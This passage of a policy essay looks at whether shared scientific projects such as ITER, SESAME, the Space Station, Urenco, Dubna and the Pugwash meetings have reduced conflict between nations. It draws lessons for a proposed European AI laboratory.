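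In June 2020 Chinese and Indian soldiers fought on their disputed border, and at least 24 died. Six weeks later ITER, the international fusion project, formally began assembling its reactor with parts from both countries. Russia has also kept its role in ITER despite European sanctions, because the project still relies on Russian expertise and technology, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026). ITER has continued through conflicts involving its members, but there is no sign that it has prevented any.

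SESAME, a laboratory in Jordan that produces intense X-rays for research, was founded partly to promote reconciliation. Its founders modelled it on CERN, and its members have included Israel, Iran, Pakistan, Turkey, Egypt and the Palestinian Authority. Scientists from countries with no diplomatic relations have sat together on its council. In 2010 bombs in Tehran killed two Iranian physicists who had been involved with SESAME, and Iran blamed Israel. The laboratory opened in 2017 and kept operating after the war in Gaza began in 2023. But Israel and Iran have since attacked each other directly, and neither government seems to have given the shared laboratory any weight in deciding to do so.

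SESAME is arguably too small and too new to be a fair test, though EFAI would also be small and new. SESAME's real achievement is that people from mutually hostile countries know and trust each other, which could help if their governments ever want to make peace.

### Why the Space Station survived

The International Space Station is a better test of whether rivals can keep a shared project going, because it brought two nuclear powers together in a programme that cost far more than CERN. Again, political change came first, and the United States invited Russia to join in 1993, two years after the Soviet Union collapsed. American officials wanted to give Russian rocket engineers a reason not to work for countries such as Iran, and Russia agreed that year to limit a sale of rocket technology to India. This is one of the few cases in which the promise of a shared facility helped change what a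 government did about weapons technology.

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States imposed sanctions, and Russian officials threatened to stop carrying American astronauts, according to SciTechDaily. Russia had leverage because the United States had retired the space shuttle and could not reach the International Space Station without Russian help. Yet work in space continued without significant interruption, War on the Rocks reports.

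Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 strained the partnership further. The head of the Russian space agency threatened to end it, but in May the head of NASA told senators that nothing had interrupted the professional relationship, according to WNYC's *Russia's war in Ukraine is threatening an outpost of cooperation in space* (2022). That autumn a cosmonaut flew to the station on an American spacecraft. In July 2026 Russia's space chief said the two countries would run the station together through 2030, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). They signed no documents, however, according to the Russian military television channel Zvezda's *Россия и США договорились продолжить совместную работу на МКС до 2030 года* (2026). In November they extended their agreement to carry each other's crews, according to Lenta.ru's *НАСА и «Роскосмос»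 продлили соглашение о перекрестных полетах на МКС* (2026).

The International Space Station partnership has lasted much more because of engineering than trust. Russian engines keep the station in orbit, and American solar panels supply much of its electricity. Neither country could take its half home or easily run the station alone. A joint AI laboratory would lack this protection, because either side could copy a finished model and leave. To recreate it, the two governments would have to depend on each other for something they could not copy, such as chips, and each would worry about being dependent on the other in a war.

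Sharing the International Space Station did not restrain the American or Russian military. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test, and the debris endangered the station's crew, including two Russians, and forced them to take shelter.

China was left out of the International Space Station. A 2011 American law bars NASA from working with China without special approval, and in 2021 China launched the first part of its own station. Chinese leaders had approved a long-term plan in 1992 that included a station, so exclusion may have strengthened their resolve without being the cause. As with CERN and Dubna, the side left out built a separate facility. Exclusion probably had little effect on relations between the United States and China, but it removed a reason for the two to work together.

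### Secrets that left with the staff

Shared projects can also spread dangerous skills, and Urenco is the clearest example. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up this partnership under a 1970 treaty to enrich uranium for power stations, using centrifuges that can also make material for bombs.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor in 1972. In late 1974 his employers sent him to Urenco's plant at Almelo for about two weeks to help translate secret German centrifuge designs into Dutch, although he had not had the security checks for such work. By then India had tested a nuclear device, and Khan had offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister. At the end of 1975 he went home on holiday and did not return. He took designs with him, and he knew who supplied the parts, which was just as useful.

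Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and Iran's first centrifuges at Natanz were based on a design he had stolen. Israel and the United States bombed Natanz in 2025. Iran would have looked for other suppliers, so it would be an exaggeration to say that Urenco, a civilian partnership between three friendly democracies, caused that war. But its technology gave Pakistan and Iran a much faster route to enriched uranium, and both later fought wars in which their nuclear programmes raised the stakes.

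Sharing centrifuge technology within Urenco helped A. Q. Khan steal it, because the German partner's secret designs had to be translated for the Dutch partner and Khan was given them to translate. A purely national project could also have hired Khan, but it would have had fewer reasons to send its designs to a translator. A thief could use stolen AI model weights without first building a factory, which the centrifuge designs required.

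Eurochemic is a milder case. Thirteen European countries owned the company, which ran a plant at Mol in Belgium from 1966 to 1974 that extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel. The owners shared its technical reports and trained staff there. West Germany and Italy opened small plants of their own around 1970, so the skills probably spread. None of the members that lacked nuclear weapons went on to build any, though several had considered it. Saint-Gobain, the French company that led the plant's design, later agreed to design a much larger one for Pakistan, but France withdrew under American pressure. Saint-Gobain had already worked on France's own military plant, so it had not needed Eurochemic to learn how to design one.

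Dubna had a more serious effect. It was founded to bind its members together, but it trained physicists who later helped one of them, China, build nuclear weapons. Wang Ganchang, a Chinese physicist who became one of its deputy directors, led a team there that discovered a new particle in 1959. He went home at the end of 1960 and became one of the leaders of China's nuclear weapons programme, which Zhou Guangzhao, another physicist who had worked at Dubna, also joined. By 1969 the Soviet Union was considering whether to attack that programme. Dubna was not decisive, because the Soviet Union had given China more direct help with the bomb in the 1950s.

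### Do countries that share organisations fight less?

There are too few shared laboratories for statistical analysis, but political scientists have tested the broader claim that international organisations make peace more likely. Its best-known supporters, Bruce Russett and John Oneal, studied pairs of countries over roughly a century, up to 1992, in *Triangulating Peace* (2001). Pairs that belonged to more of the same organisations had fewer militarised disputes (threats, displays or uses of force), even after Russett and Oneal allowed for democracy, trade, alliances, distance and relative power.

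Friendly countries join more organisations together, so an organisation can appear to reduce disputes even if it has no effect. Suppose 1,000 pairs of countries are friendly, with a 1% chance of a dispute each year, and 1,000 are hostile, with a 5% chance. If 80% of the friendly pairs and 20% of the hostile ones join an organisation that has no effect, the 1,000 member pairs will have an average of 8 + 10 = 18 disputes a year, and the 1,000 non-member pairs will have 2 + 40 = 42. The organisation will appear to have cut disputes by more than half.

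Russett and Oneal tested for this problem and found that peace did lead countries to join organisations, but they argued that the effect ran in both directions. Their result for organisations was less robust than those for democracy and trade, and no statistical control can fully account for how friendly two governments are.

Charles Boehmer, Erik Gartzke and Timothy Nordstrom reached a narrower conclusion in *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?* (2004). They argued against counting every organisation equally, because a body that sets standards for olive oil is unlikely to stop a war. They sorted organisations by purpose and by how much they could do, from those that only hold meetings to those that can mediate, judge disputes or punish members. Only organisations with a security mandate and strong institutions seemed to reduce disputes, and they worked better when their members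 were not badly divided.

By that standard, EFAI should do little for peace even among its own members. It has no security mandate, and nobody has proposed giving it the power to settle disputes. A joint facility with inspectors and binding rules would come closer to meeting the standard, but its two main members, the United States and China, would be badly divided. They already belong to dozens of the same organisations, and a shared laboratory would barely increase that number.

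These studies also provide almost no evidence about effects on outsiders. They compare pairs of states that share organisations with pairs that do not, so they cannot show whether an organisation made its members more threatening to a country that had stayed out or been refused. NATO, for example, may have made war between its members less likely while alarming Moscow, but a comparison based on shared memberships would capture only the first effect. For EFAI, the second effect is the one that matters for great-power conflict.

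### Pugwash and the missile-defence treaty

The best constructivist case is a series of meetings rather than a shared laboratory. Twenty-two scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons, and the meetings became regular. Emanuel Adler's 1992 account of how arms-control ideas spread and Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) give these contacts some credit for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

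At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, two Americans, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, argued that protecting cities from retaliation is an offensive act, a point Jervis also made later, and that the other side will respond with more missiles. The Soviet participants were sceptical at first. When Robert McNamara explained the same reasoning to the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967, Kosygin answered angrily that defence was moral and attack was not.

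Some Soviet scientists had begun to change their minds about missile defence. In July 1967 Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote privately to the leadership in favour of limiting it. When formal talks began in late 1969, Soviet negotiators soon accepted that defences could drive the arms race. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to have missile defences at no more than two sites each.

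Cost and strategy offer a simpler explanation. The missile defence system the Soviet Union was building around Moscow worked poorly, and planners had cut it back. The United States had announced its own system in 1967 and was ahead in the technology. Soviet leaders had good reason to stop a contest they expected to lose, whatever they had heard from scientists. On 24 June 1968 the American Senate voted to keep funding the system, and three days later the Soviet foreign minister said his government was ready to talk. Moscow is unlikely to have made that decision in three days, but the American programme had been putting pressure on it for months.

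Neither explanation is complete. Cost can explain why the Soviet Union wanted to limit American defences, but it is a weaker explanation for why Soviet officials adopted an argument that also applied to their own defences. They could have said in public that defence was good and still bargained for a ceiling. Evangelista points out that the Soviet system was very centralised, so a few scientists who persuaded the right officials could change policy quickly. The American programme probably made a deal urgent, and the scientists helped both governments see what kind of deal would make them safer.

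The ideas behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not keep it in force permanently. The United States withdrew in 2002 under President George W. Bush, who thought the danger now came from countries such as North Korea. Russia later cited the withdrawal as a reason for developing new nuclear weapons.

Pugwash needed only some travel money and hosts whom both sides would visit, not an accelerator or data centre. It had influence because many of its guests had designed weapons or advised leaders, so their governments could not easily dismiss them as naive. EFAI could hold similar meetings with Chinese and American researchers for a small part of its budget, but it would need to invite people who know what the most advanced systems can do and whom officials at home listen to. Most of those people work for the companies and military programmes that EFAI's founders want Europe to depend on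 less.
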